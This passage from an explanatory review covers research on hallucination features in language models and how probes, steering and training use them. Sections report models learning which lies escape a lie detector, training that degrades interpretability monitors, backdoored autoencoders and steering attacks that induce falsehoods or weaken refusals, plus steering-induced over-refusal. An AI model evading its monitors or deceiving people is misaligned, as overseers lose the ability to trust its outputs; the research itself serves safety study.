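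In the smaller model, 2B, one of the two top features is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the other, an unknown-entity feature, is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The best such features are in the middle layers, and the researchers found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity features were active more often on these.

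In one example, the Gemma chat model declines to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a fictitious basketball player. Several experiments suggest why. The unknown-entity feature becomes active at the end of the name. Later in the network, some attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another, normally retrieve facts about the named entity. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-entity direction makes them attend less even to known ones. The model seems to abstain because the heads retrieve little about the entity. When the researchers added the known-entity direction instead, the model made up an answer about Brown.

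Ferrando and colleagues also measured this effect on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2B model abstain almost every time, far more often than adding randomly chosen SAE directions did. Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstention slightly, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced it a lot. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. The added vectors were also large, around twice the length of the activation vector.

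In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On their account, a "can't answer" circuit is active by default, and features for known entities switch it off. They suggest that hallucination often occurs when these features switch the circuit off by mistake, so that the model starts answering without having the answer. The invented reply about Wilson Brown is what one would expect from triggering this mistake on purpose. In Gemma, however, removing the signal for unfamiliar names had a larger effect than adding the one for familiar names, so the models may differ in which signal has more effect.

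This finding is attractive for alignment because the model does not have to be taught to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. The autoencoders were trained on the Gemma base model, before chat training, yet their features influence when the chat model abstains. Chat training seems to have used a distinction that was already in the base model, much as the H-Neurons' signal was already present in base models. To make a model more honest, a developer might only have to make it rely more on that distinction.

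However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. DeepSeek, for example, may well have seen Adam Kalai's name without learning his birthday. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that are active just before a wrong answer. On ordinary text, the best one in the earlier Gemma 2B chat model responds to passages about facts nobody has disclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. That is well below the figures for trained probes, but the feature can be read before the model starts its answer, when a system could still run a search.

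Models can also have neurons that respond selectively to one entity, as Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. Silencing such a neuron can make the model lose access to facts about that entity. Not every entity has a reliable neuron, though popular ones are more likely to. A general familiarity signal is more practical for a monitor because it also covers the obscure names on which models are most likely to guess.

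### Steering towards true answers

Inference-time intervention (ITI) is the best-known early attempt to correct answers by steering. Li and colleagues developed it on LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, each with several true and false answers. The method has four steps.

First, the researchers fed the model each question together with one of its answers and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Second, they trained a separate probe on each head. Most heads carried little information, but the best one distinguished true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Third, they selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and computed for each a direction θ, pointing from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. Fourth,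 while the model was writing, they shifted each selected head's output u at every token:

u → u + α · σ · θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, so the chosen value, α = 15, shifts them by 15 standard deviations. The shift is the same for every token, so developers can build it into the model's parameters once and run the edited model with no extra computation.

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, both versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The gain depended on the direction used for steering. In a comparison on LLaMA-7B, the model scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, and 42.3% with the truthful one.

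In one test, the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than ITI. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 43.5% with ITI, 49.5% with the example prompt, and 51.4% with both. Steering therefore improved results when added to good prompting but was no substitute for it, at least in that model.

The average difference between true and false answers may also reflect other things, such as wording or topic. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) is designed to separate truthfulness from these other factors. An autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and reconstructs them, maps each activation into two spaces, one for meaning and one for truthfulness. The method then uses contrastive learning, which pulls examples of the same kind together and pushes different kinds apart, to find a direction from untruthful to truthful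 in the truthfulness space. It shifts the activation along that direction and converts it back into a form the model can use.

TruthX improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA by an average of 20% across 13 models. As with ITI, users have to choose how strongly to steer. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) applied TruthX to Llama-2-7B with edits in 10 layers and a strength of 4.5, the settings that had worked best in the original experiments. Reversing the edit makes the model hallucinate, which is good evidence that the direction is related to truthfulness and is also why critics worry about it.

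Different questions may also need different corrections, which a fixed vector can't provide. *TruthFlow* (2025) trains a model to compute a separate correction vector for each question, and reports large gains in truthfulness that carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

### Keeping summaries to their source

ITI and TruthX aim at truth about the world, whereas O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, looked for statements that the supplied text does not support. They gave a language model a news article followed by a summary sentence and trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the final full stop. Because the probe uses activations from a model reading the text, that model need not be the one that wrote it.

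With Gemma-2-9B as the reader, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two collections of news articles. F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4.1 models were instructed to write the false sentences, which may have telltale features that natural errors lack. On short stories with a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the score fell to 0.75, though it was 0.84 with the larger Gemma-2-27B.

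The researchers then tested whether the direction also controls what a model writes. They trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, scaled its direction by a factor between −60 and +60, and added it once, just before the model began a summary. The model wrote 128 summaries at each setting, and GPT-4.1 checked them for unsupported content. The hallucination rate was 86% at +60 and 35% at −60, but the repetition rate was under 5% at +60 and 84% at −60.

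A likely reason appears in another of their experiments. When they ran a probe of this kind on a million ordinary text passages, the lowest-scoring passages were consistently repetitive, such as quoted forum posts and formulaic technical prose. The direction may therefore run from repetition at the low end to invention at the high end. Repeating existing text avoids adding anything false, but a summary that does this is of little use. O'Neill and colleagues show that the direction strongly affects hallucination, and also that a probe can separate two kinds of text almost perfectly even if its direction is not a good one for steering.

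### What steering costs in answers and ability

Steered models become more truthful partly by answering less, and critics object that this is the main reason. Li and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment", and that beyond a certain strength the combined score for truth and informativeness fell. At the settings they chose, Vicuna's share of true answers rose by 33 points, from 55.6% to 88.6%. Dividing the combined scores by these figures gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 93% to 84%, so the extra uninformative replies probably account for less than a third of the improvement.

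The evidence on whether steering weakens a model's other abilities is mixed. Steering improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions it had not been tuned for, from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 46.6% to 51.3% on a set of real Google queries. But it made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's average prediction loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means the probability it gave the actual next token fell by about half. For LLaMA-7B, that probability fell by closer to a quarter. Users who ask for an essay might notice this damage, which multiple-choice tests are unlikely to reveal.

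Correcting too strongly has caused visible problems in other models too. Gemma declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player when Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction, and the summaries in O'Neill and colleagues' study became repetitive. Constant steering affects every answer, including those that were already right. One remedy would be to steer only when a probe indicates a likely error. False alarms would still do some harm, but the model would otherwise work as before.

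### From accuracy to other values

These methods most directly help a model be honest about uncertainty. A monitor that replaces a guess with "I don't know", or a stronger response to an unfamiliar name, makes the model's output reflect what it has learned. The improvement is measurable, but at present the model also gives many fewer correct answers.

ITI and TruthX address a narrower kind of truthfulness than their names suggest. Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common human misconceptions. This has some ethical relevance, since the questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a model that repeats popular falsehoods can do harm. But a model that resists a widespread belief may still give in to the user it is talking to, so someone would have to test separately whether the same steering reduces flattery.

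The direction that O'Neill and colleagues found concerns faithfulness to a document. A company wants that faithfulness from an assistant that summarises contracts, but an assistant that faithfully summarises a false article will repeat its false claims.

Among these run-time experiments, only the one on H-Neurons measured flattery and harmful compliance directly, and its effects were modest. Researchers have also steered models along persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, though their main promise is in training. Adding a linear probe cannot weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, because it reads the activations without changing them, but steering towards truthfulness may do so even when accuracy improves.

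## How hallucination features could align models through training

A developer could also use a hallucination feature during training and discard it afterwards, so the finished model needs no edits or monitor. The two best-developed methods are adding the feature's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) and using a hallucination probe as a reward.

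### Persona vectors and the data they flag

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for character traits including hallucination, sycophancy and "evil". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), extracting a vector requires only a plain-language description of the trait.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the steps. A language model answers questions designed to bring out the trait, first under a prompt that asks for it and then under a prompt that asks for its opposite. A second model acts as judge and discards answers that don't fit. The researchers then run the model they want to change on both sets and take the difference between its average activations over the response tokens:

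v = h̄_trait − h̄_anti-trait

This gives one vector per layer, and the usual choice is the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

This method is less suited to hallucination than to evil, because a persona vector for hallucination comes from answers that a model made up when prompted to do so. The vector may therefore represent deliberate invention more than the unnoticed error behind ordinary wrong answers, which were the source of the H-Neurons.

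Developers can use the vector v to screen data before training. They run the examples through the model and project the activations onto v. A high projection suggests that training on those examples would strengthen the trait. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies this to sycophancy. It first checks that steering along the direction can both increase and reduce sycophancy, then measures how strongly the data from each training stage activates that direction.

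*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona directions in the open model Qwen3.6-27B to compare two collections of texts that implant the same false facts in different ways. The sycophancy direction separated the collections on all seven facts, while the difference along the hallucination direction was close to zero. Both collections teach falsehoods, so they may activate the hallucination direction equally. A more serious limit is that screening finds only the traits someone chose in advance, so a developer who screens for hallucination alone will miss a dataset that teaches manipulation.

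### Why adding a trait can remove it

Preventative steering adds the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The developer therefore steers the model towards hallucination during training to prevent it from hallucinating later.

Suppose fitting the training text requires an activation of 5 along v, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training raises it by 4. If the developer adds 6 during training, the total starts at 7, so training lowers the model's own contribution from 1 to −1 to reach 5. Once the developer removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it had at the start. If the developer adds only 2, the total starts at 3, and training still raises the model's own contribution, but by 2 instead of 4.

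Grant and colleagues measured something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on "evil" answers. Ordinary training raised the model's average projection on the evil vector by 5.7. With preventative steering, the projection ended up 7.0 below its starting point. At the strength they mainly used, the vector also raised the average prediction loss on the training text from 3.70 to 3.97. This fits the overshoot in the example better than it fits the common explanation that the vector accounts for the trait in the data and so leaves the model less to learn. If that were the whole explanation, the loss should have fallen.

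The researchers also changed the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model to fit the text. Without using a steering vector, they forced the gradient's component along v to point away from evil. After one pass through the data, the model scored 0.5 out of 100 for evil, against 90.0 with ordinary training. Deleting the component instead of reversing it had almost no effect, with a score of 89.6. Training can evidently teach the trait through other directions when this one is unavailable. Reversing the signal cannot fully explain preventative steering, which still gave some protection when the researchers deleted the component.

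### Preventative steering works poorly on hallucination

Preventative steering reduced the model's evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 when the training data was intensely evil, and from 34.3 to 1.3 when it was moderately evil. Stronger steering protected the model almost completely against the intense data, but it also stopped the model from learning harmless things. Even moderate steering interfered with this learning. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, the unsteered model wrote 99.4% in capitals, while the moderately steered model wrote only 50.8%.

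The results for hallucination were much weaker. The score fell from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3-4B. Inoculation prompting did better in Qwen3-4B, lowering the score to 56.3. This method puts a request for the trait before each training example and leaves it out after training.

Steering may have failed because the hallucination vector left out much of what the model learned from the data. In Qwen3-4B, even without steering, the gradient from the hallucination data did not push the activations further along the vector at the start of training, yet the model learned to hallucinate almost all the time. This could be because the vector represents invention on request, though Grant and colleagues do not test this explanation.

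Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried the method on three models and also measured refusal. Fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait in question to between 89% and 100%. For hallucination, the results with the strongest steering were:

| Model | Hallucination after steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
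|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector thus affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination. Training on made-up answers seems to weaken refusals by itself, since Llama's attack success rate was 61% after training on the hallucination data but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Steering may mostly have prevented that damage. Either way, the result supports the connection between hallucination and harmful compliance that Gao and colleagues propose, but it doesn't help developers much with hallucination itself.

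The improvement in refusals was also limited, as the steered Qwen models still complied with 25% to 43% of requests on another set of unsafe prompts. Steering against sycophancy produced small changes whose direction varied from test to test. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the large drops in the table are more informative than the small shifts.

Accuracy on MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the steering strengths for any one trait and model, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed all of this. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) extended their own work to teaching a model new facts and to harmless training data. Tang and colleagues report that Chen and Arditi recommend the method because it preserves MMLU accuracy, but object that MMLU does not measure refusals, which a developer might have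 to protect separately during fine-tuning.

### Taking an unwanted trait out of the reward

Much of the later training of a chatbot uses a reward, a number that measures how good an answer is. The model learns to produce answers with high rewards while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the known solution to this problem:

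π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π* is that probability after ideal training, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7.

Suppose that people tend to prefer confident answers, so that overconfidence earns an extra point even when it adds nothing of value. If a probe gives each answer a score s for overconfidence, a developer can subtract it:

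r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

When λ · s equals the undeserved point, the advantage disappears. Bhalla and colleagues show that preventative steering, inoculation prompting and removing selected data can all be understood as taking the same term out of what the model learns.

The researchers tested the four methods by planting traits, including overconfidence, in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. Rewriting about 5% of the examples was enough to teach each trait. Steering, inoculation prompting and subtracting the score usually reduced the trait substantially, while removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer. Planted traits are an easy case, because the researchers know what to look for and can generate clean examples. Natural overconfidence may be harder to separate from justified confidence.

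### Using probes to reward corrections

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used probes as the reward for reinforcement learning. Checking facts by web search is too slow and expensive for this kind of training, which may need to score a very large number of attempts. They therefore used web search only once, to label training data for the probes, and then used the probes to score the attempts.

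The experiments used Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions from Obeso and colleagues that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marked the factual claims in Gemma's answers and labelled each as supported or hallucinated. One probe learned to find the claims, and another learned to estimate whether a claim was false.

When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score whether a retraction or correction solves the problem. To calculate the reward, the system multiplies the probe's score by Gemma's ratings of whether the reply is readable and on topic, so gibberish gets a low reward even if a probe scores it highly. A retraction is easier to get right than a correction because it only has to identify the error and express doubt. To keep the model from always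 retracting, the researchers adjusted the reward to maintain about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost roughly $3,800, while the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also better at choosing repairs. When the system generated 256 candidate repairs for each hallucination, using the probes to pick one succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than asking Gemma to rate the candidates out of ten.

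### How much of the reduction came from training

The complete system, which chose each repair from 32 candidates, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model's own writing. Another 13 came from the repairs themselves, and 35 came from inserting repairs as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

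The headline figure therefore depends mostly on probes that keep working after training. Inserted repairs reduced later hallucinations by 24.9% even when the untrained Gemma wrote them, according to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter article on the same research. A developer who wanted a model that needs no monitoring would get the 10% reduction. That improvement is small but real, and the model didn't achieve it by saying less, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

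Other side effects were also small. The MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on nine other tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one point. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Repeated or severe repairs occasionally made an answer degenerate. None of the reported standard benchmarks tests refusal, so the results could not have shown the kind of change that Tang and colleagues found.

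The full system still misses many errors. It caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and of those it corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, so about a third of all hallucinations were adequately repaired. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

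### Tracing flattery and wider misalignment to features

OpenAI researchers have applied a related approach to behaviour other than factual error. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for SAE features that make a bad answer more likely than a good answer to the same prompt. For each feature i they computed

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

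where dᵢ is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is its average over many other prompts, and g shows how a small change in the activation would affect the loss on the answer. The score is high when the feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more probable. It is an approximation, but it avoids a separate run of the model for each of roughly two million features. The researchers then subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's and steered with the top 100 features to see which ones changed behaviour.

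One model had been trained on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in many other ways. Another sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

This feature is active on heated political writing, and steering with it makes text aggressive and inflammatory, so the researchers call it "provocative"; it does not represent falsehood. The study gives good reason to think that internal features can help diagnose flattery and broader misconduct, but less reason to think that a hallucination feature underlies them, even though one of the models misbehaved after learning false information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested only diagnosis and steering, so their experiments do not show what would happen if a developer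 subtracted such a feature's activation from a reward.

### When a model learns to satisfy the detector

Any detector makes mistakes, and training a model to pass one may teach it to exploit those mistakes rather than to be honest. A forum post, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique" and warns that optimising against a method for reading a model eventually degrades the method. The model would then still hallucinate, but the detector would no longer reveal it.

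Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts part of the objection. It agrees that if training adjusts a model directly through a probe, the model learns to change its activations until the probe's score is low, without changing its behaviour. Prasad and colleagues instead run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model in training. Training cannot alter the copy's activations, so the model in training can raise its reward only by writing something different.

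Afterwards they ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose repairs. The success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy, which is good evidence that training had not hidden the signal. They add that further optimisation might still hide it.

A frozen copy does not protect against text it misjudges. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up a harsher test with 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one example, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer conceals that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and used it to label the data. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These scores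 imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing lie when they don't notice it.

In reinforcement learning, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the data. At a detection rate near 70%, lying at random would have earned less than telling the truth. If the detector catches a share q of lies, a random lie earns 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q points on average, which exceeds the 1 point for the truth only when q is below one third. The model must therefore have learned which lies escape detection. The trained models did evade the detector almost every time, even though it read activations from an untouched copy of the original model.

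The same study also found conditions under which models became honest. The model's answers were deceptive 8% of the time when the detector caught 95% of lies, compared with 93% of the time when the detector caught 57%. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model also reduced lying. When the penalty was very weak, every answer followed one template that began with a show of caution. Another method, which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers instead of answers it generates during training, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

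Prasad and colleagues' method gives a model less reason to evade detection. It never rewards an undetected fabrication more than the truth, and it rewards the model for correcting claims the monitor has already flagged rather than for avoiding flags. This probably contributed as much to their good result as the frozen copy did. But commercial training also rewards answers that people like, and Sharma and colleagues found that these can include sycophantic ones. Combining such a reward with a hallucination probe would bring back some of the incentive to evade detection that existed in Cundy and Gleave's test.

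Even a highly accurate detector is not guaranteed to be safe either. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a very small model, but performance collapsed when they used the probe in the reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a milder failure in a robot-control model, where selecting actions by SAE features greatly increased the internal reward but did not make the robot succeed more often.

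Goodfire also proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Probes that need little compute could supply rewards during training, and slower, more thorough methods could examine the finished model. The company calls this solution hypothetical and acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent information, so a model that evades one tool could evade another. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, two of Goodfire's leaders say the techniques are immature and probably should not yet be used on the most advanced models.

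## How adversaries could use the same features

To correct hallucination through a model's internals, a developer must first find which internal change accompanies more of it. Critics conclude that the research is dual-use, meaning that the same result can serve both good and harmful purposes. They argue that a feature that controls a behaviour can be used to strengthen or weaken it, that finding the feature shows which direction does which, and that publishing the result therefore gives every reader both.

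Several experiments already described suggest that adversaries could use the same features to induce hallucination. They include the reversed TruthX edit, Gemma's invented answer about a fictitious basketball player, and the amplified H-Neurons. An attacker may have an easier task than a developer. In O'Neill and colleagues' work, summaries became repetitive when the model was steered away from hallucination, but not when steered towards it. An attacker who only wants to make a model unreliable also does not need to preserve its correct answers, as a developer does.

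### One method for monitoring and steering

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) uses one method both to detect concepts inside a model and to strengthen or weaken them. A preprint from a year earlier, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B.

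For each layer, the researchers train a predictor f to estimate from an activation vector x whether a text shows the concept. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which a small change to x would raise the estimate fastest. Over n training examples they compute the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

whose leading eigenvector is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive overall. They then retrain the predictor with more weight on such directions and repeat the calculation, hence the name recursive feature machine. The monitor combines the projections of new activations onto the directions from all layers. For steering, the researchers add a multiple of each layer's direction to its activations.

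The method works well as a monitor on some tests. On question-answering examples from the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, it was 93.8% accurate using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers asked models to judge the same material, GPT-4o reached 65.2% and Llama itself reached 60.0%. On FAVA, another hallucination benchmark, the method scored 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Ordinary logistic regression, combined across layers, reached 93.5% on HaluEval, so most of the advantage there comes from reading the activations rather than from the new algorithm. The method also detects harmful requests. On AgentHarm, a collection of such requests, its best F1 score with Llama-3.3-70B was 0.85, against 0.13 for GPT-4o.

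The evidence for steering towards hallucination is weaker because the preprint gives examples but no rate. In one, the steered model was asked whether forest fires cause earthquakes and replied with a pseudo-mathematical estimate of the percentage of forest fires that do.

The *Science* paper's team steered Llama, DeepSeek and other open models on 512 concepts, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists the five classes of concept as fears, experts, moods, locations and personas. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the *Science* paper, reports that the original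 set-up successfully steered 49.3% of the 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. That figure covers concepts such as a fear of marriage, and hallucination may be easier or harder to steer.

The *Science* team also observed that newer and larger models were more steerable, which would help attackers. But *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with OLMo 2, an open model family. When steered towards hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness to a source, the 7-billion-parameter model consistently gave better results than the 32-billion one. An attacker therefore cannot count on gaining more control as models grow.

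### Whether control works both ways

Anyone can reverse the sign of a steering vector, but this does not always reverse the behaviour. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares three methods with the vector applied in both directions. Without steering, the hallucination score was 0.24. The paper's own method, HiDRA, lowered it to 0.04 in one direction and raised it to 0.33 in the other. In a second set of results, HiDRA lowered the score from 0.20 to 0.01 in one direction and raised it to 0.39 in the other.

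Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses the average difference between two sets of texts, also moved the score in both directions, but usually less strongly. A third method, SAS, hardly changed the score in either direction. Hallucination can therefore be increased or reduced, but this depends on how researchers extract the vector. The size of the effect in one direction also does not reliably predict its size in the other. In the first set of results, HiDRA lowered the score by 0.20 and raised it by 0.09, whereas in the second set CAA lowered it by 0.07 and raised it by 0.17.

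An attacker has little room to increase the number of wrong answers some models give. In Obeso and colleagues' SimpleQA test, Llama-3.3-70B without a monitor already got more than half of the questions wrong and abstained on only about a quarter. An attacker who stopped it from abstaining could add wrong answers only in that quarter. Any further increase would require turning correct answers into wrong ones, and a feature that makes a model guess may not do that.

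Amplifying neurons has another limit. Because multiplication changes nothing where a neuron is inactive, it can only strengthen a tendency that is already present.

Average effects also hide reversals on individual questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering is unreliable and often moves individual examples in the wrong direction. Later researchers reported that this happened to between 3% and 50% of examples for some combinations of model, dataset and layer. An attacker could therefore easily fail to get a false answer to one particular question, but could tolerate many reversals if the goal were to make the model less reliable in general.

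Side effects also matter less to an attacker than to a developer. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that a poor combination of method, model and target behaviour can severely disrupt other behaviours. A developer would have to reject a steering vector that did this, but an attacker would care only if the disruption revealed the tampering.

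### Whether the search labels the harmful direction

A supervised search for a hallucination feature needs labelled examples of hallucination, as the search for the H-Neurons did. These labels describe text, not the effects of changing the activations.

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For each head, they computed a vector from the average difference in activations between texts that show a concept and texts that do not. For some heads, adding this vector suppressed the concept, contrary to what most people would expect, even though the vector separated the two kinds of text very well.

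To count as inverted, a vector must have a high AUROC, a large effect in the wrong direction, and an effect that changes fairly steadily with the steering strength α. Torop and colleagues measure the size of the effect as

s = (highest score for α ≤ 0) − (lowest score for α ≥ 0)

where the score is how strongly the output shows the concept on average, and α stays within the range that leaves the text intact. If subtracting a vector raises the score to 0.7 and adding it lowers the score to 0.3, then s = 0.4. They found inverted vectors in all three models and across five concepts. One of their examples concerns myopia, a preference for immediate reward, in Olmo 3.

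Adding an inverted hallucination vector makes the model more accurate and subtracting it makes the model less accurate, so an attacker or developer who trusted its label would get the opposite of what they intended. Either could find the mistake by trying both signs. Torop and colleagues show that they could also find it without generating any text, because adding an inverted vector makes later attention heads respond as if the concept were absent. Using this test to decide which vectors to reverse improved inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The critics' second step therefore holds in a weaker form. The search narrows the possibilities to two opposite directions, and an attacker still needs a short test to identify the harmful one.

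A search can also find a direction that detects a concept but barely steers it. Beaglehole and colleagues regard it as an open question why detection and steering so often go together. In a simple example, each activation consists of two numbers. In one class of text, the first number ranges from −10 to 10 and the second is always 0. Turning such a text into its counterpart in the other class requires adding (5, 1). A detector needs only the second number, which is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, so the search can return the direction (0, 1). Steering along (0, 1) would leave out most of the required change. If a published feature is of this kind, an attacker could use it to recognise hallucination but not to cause it.

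### What publication gives away

A steering vector is specific to one model's activation space, so a vector for Llama is of no direct use on Gemma. It may still work on closely related models, since Ferrando and colleagues' features and the H-Neuron classifiers both carried over between base and tuned versions of a model. A vector published for a popular open model could therefore work on versions that other people have fine-tuned.

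Keeping a particular hallucination vector secret would protect very little once the method for finding it is known, because the method needs little time, hardware or data. UC San Diego reports that finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples, and MIT News notes that the team has made its code public.

Published methods also improve quickly. Davarmanesh and colleagues call existing steering methods brittle and show that small choices matter a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, reading the activations at a different token raised the share of concepts they could steer from 27% to 61%. Their full method reached about 95%, nearly double the figure for the *Science* set-up. If researchers fail to steer a model towards some harmful behaviour, that may reflect their choice of vector more than the model's safety.

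Defenders can also benefit from steering models in the harmful direction. Safety training makes bad outputs rare, so developers of detectors lack examples to train on. Deshpande and colleagues produced examples by steering models towards the four faults they studied, then trained detectors on them. For three of the four faults, they could build a better detector this way than with examples obtained by prompting, although the method took careful tuning and only 41 of 136 configurations beat prompting. Withholding research on how to increase hallucination would therefore also hinder safety work.

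Developers who download steering tools from others also risk being attacked through them. Trojan Activation Attack, a technique from 2023, injects malicious steering vectors into a model's activations to produce behaviour the attacker has chosen. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered SAE, a tool for inspecting and correcting models, can change what an otherwise unmodified model writes.

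### Making a model state falsehoods

Attackers may want a model to state falsehoods confidently, give in to a user's pressure or a planted claim, or comply with harmful requests. The evidence that hallucination features can serve these aims is strongest for the first, and it comes from the reversed TruthX edit and O'Neill and colleagues' summaries.

A hallucination feature does not determine which falsehood the model states, so it is better suited to sabotage, such as making a medical assistant unreliable, than to propaganda, which needs a particular claim. The propaganda-like results in the *Science* research came from strengthening a different concept, a conspiracy-minded outlook. A model then claimed that NASA was covering up a flat Earth and that the COVID vaccine was poisonous.

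The false output must also be believable. Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more of the intended fault but made the text less coherent and less varied. A saboteur who steers too strongly is therefore likely to be noticed, as is a developer who overcorrects.

### False answers from the input alone

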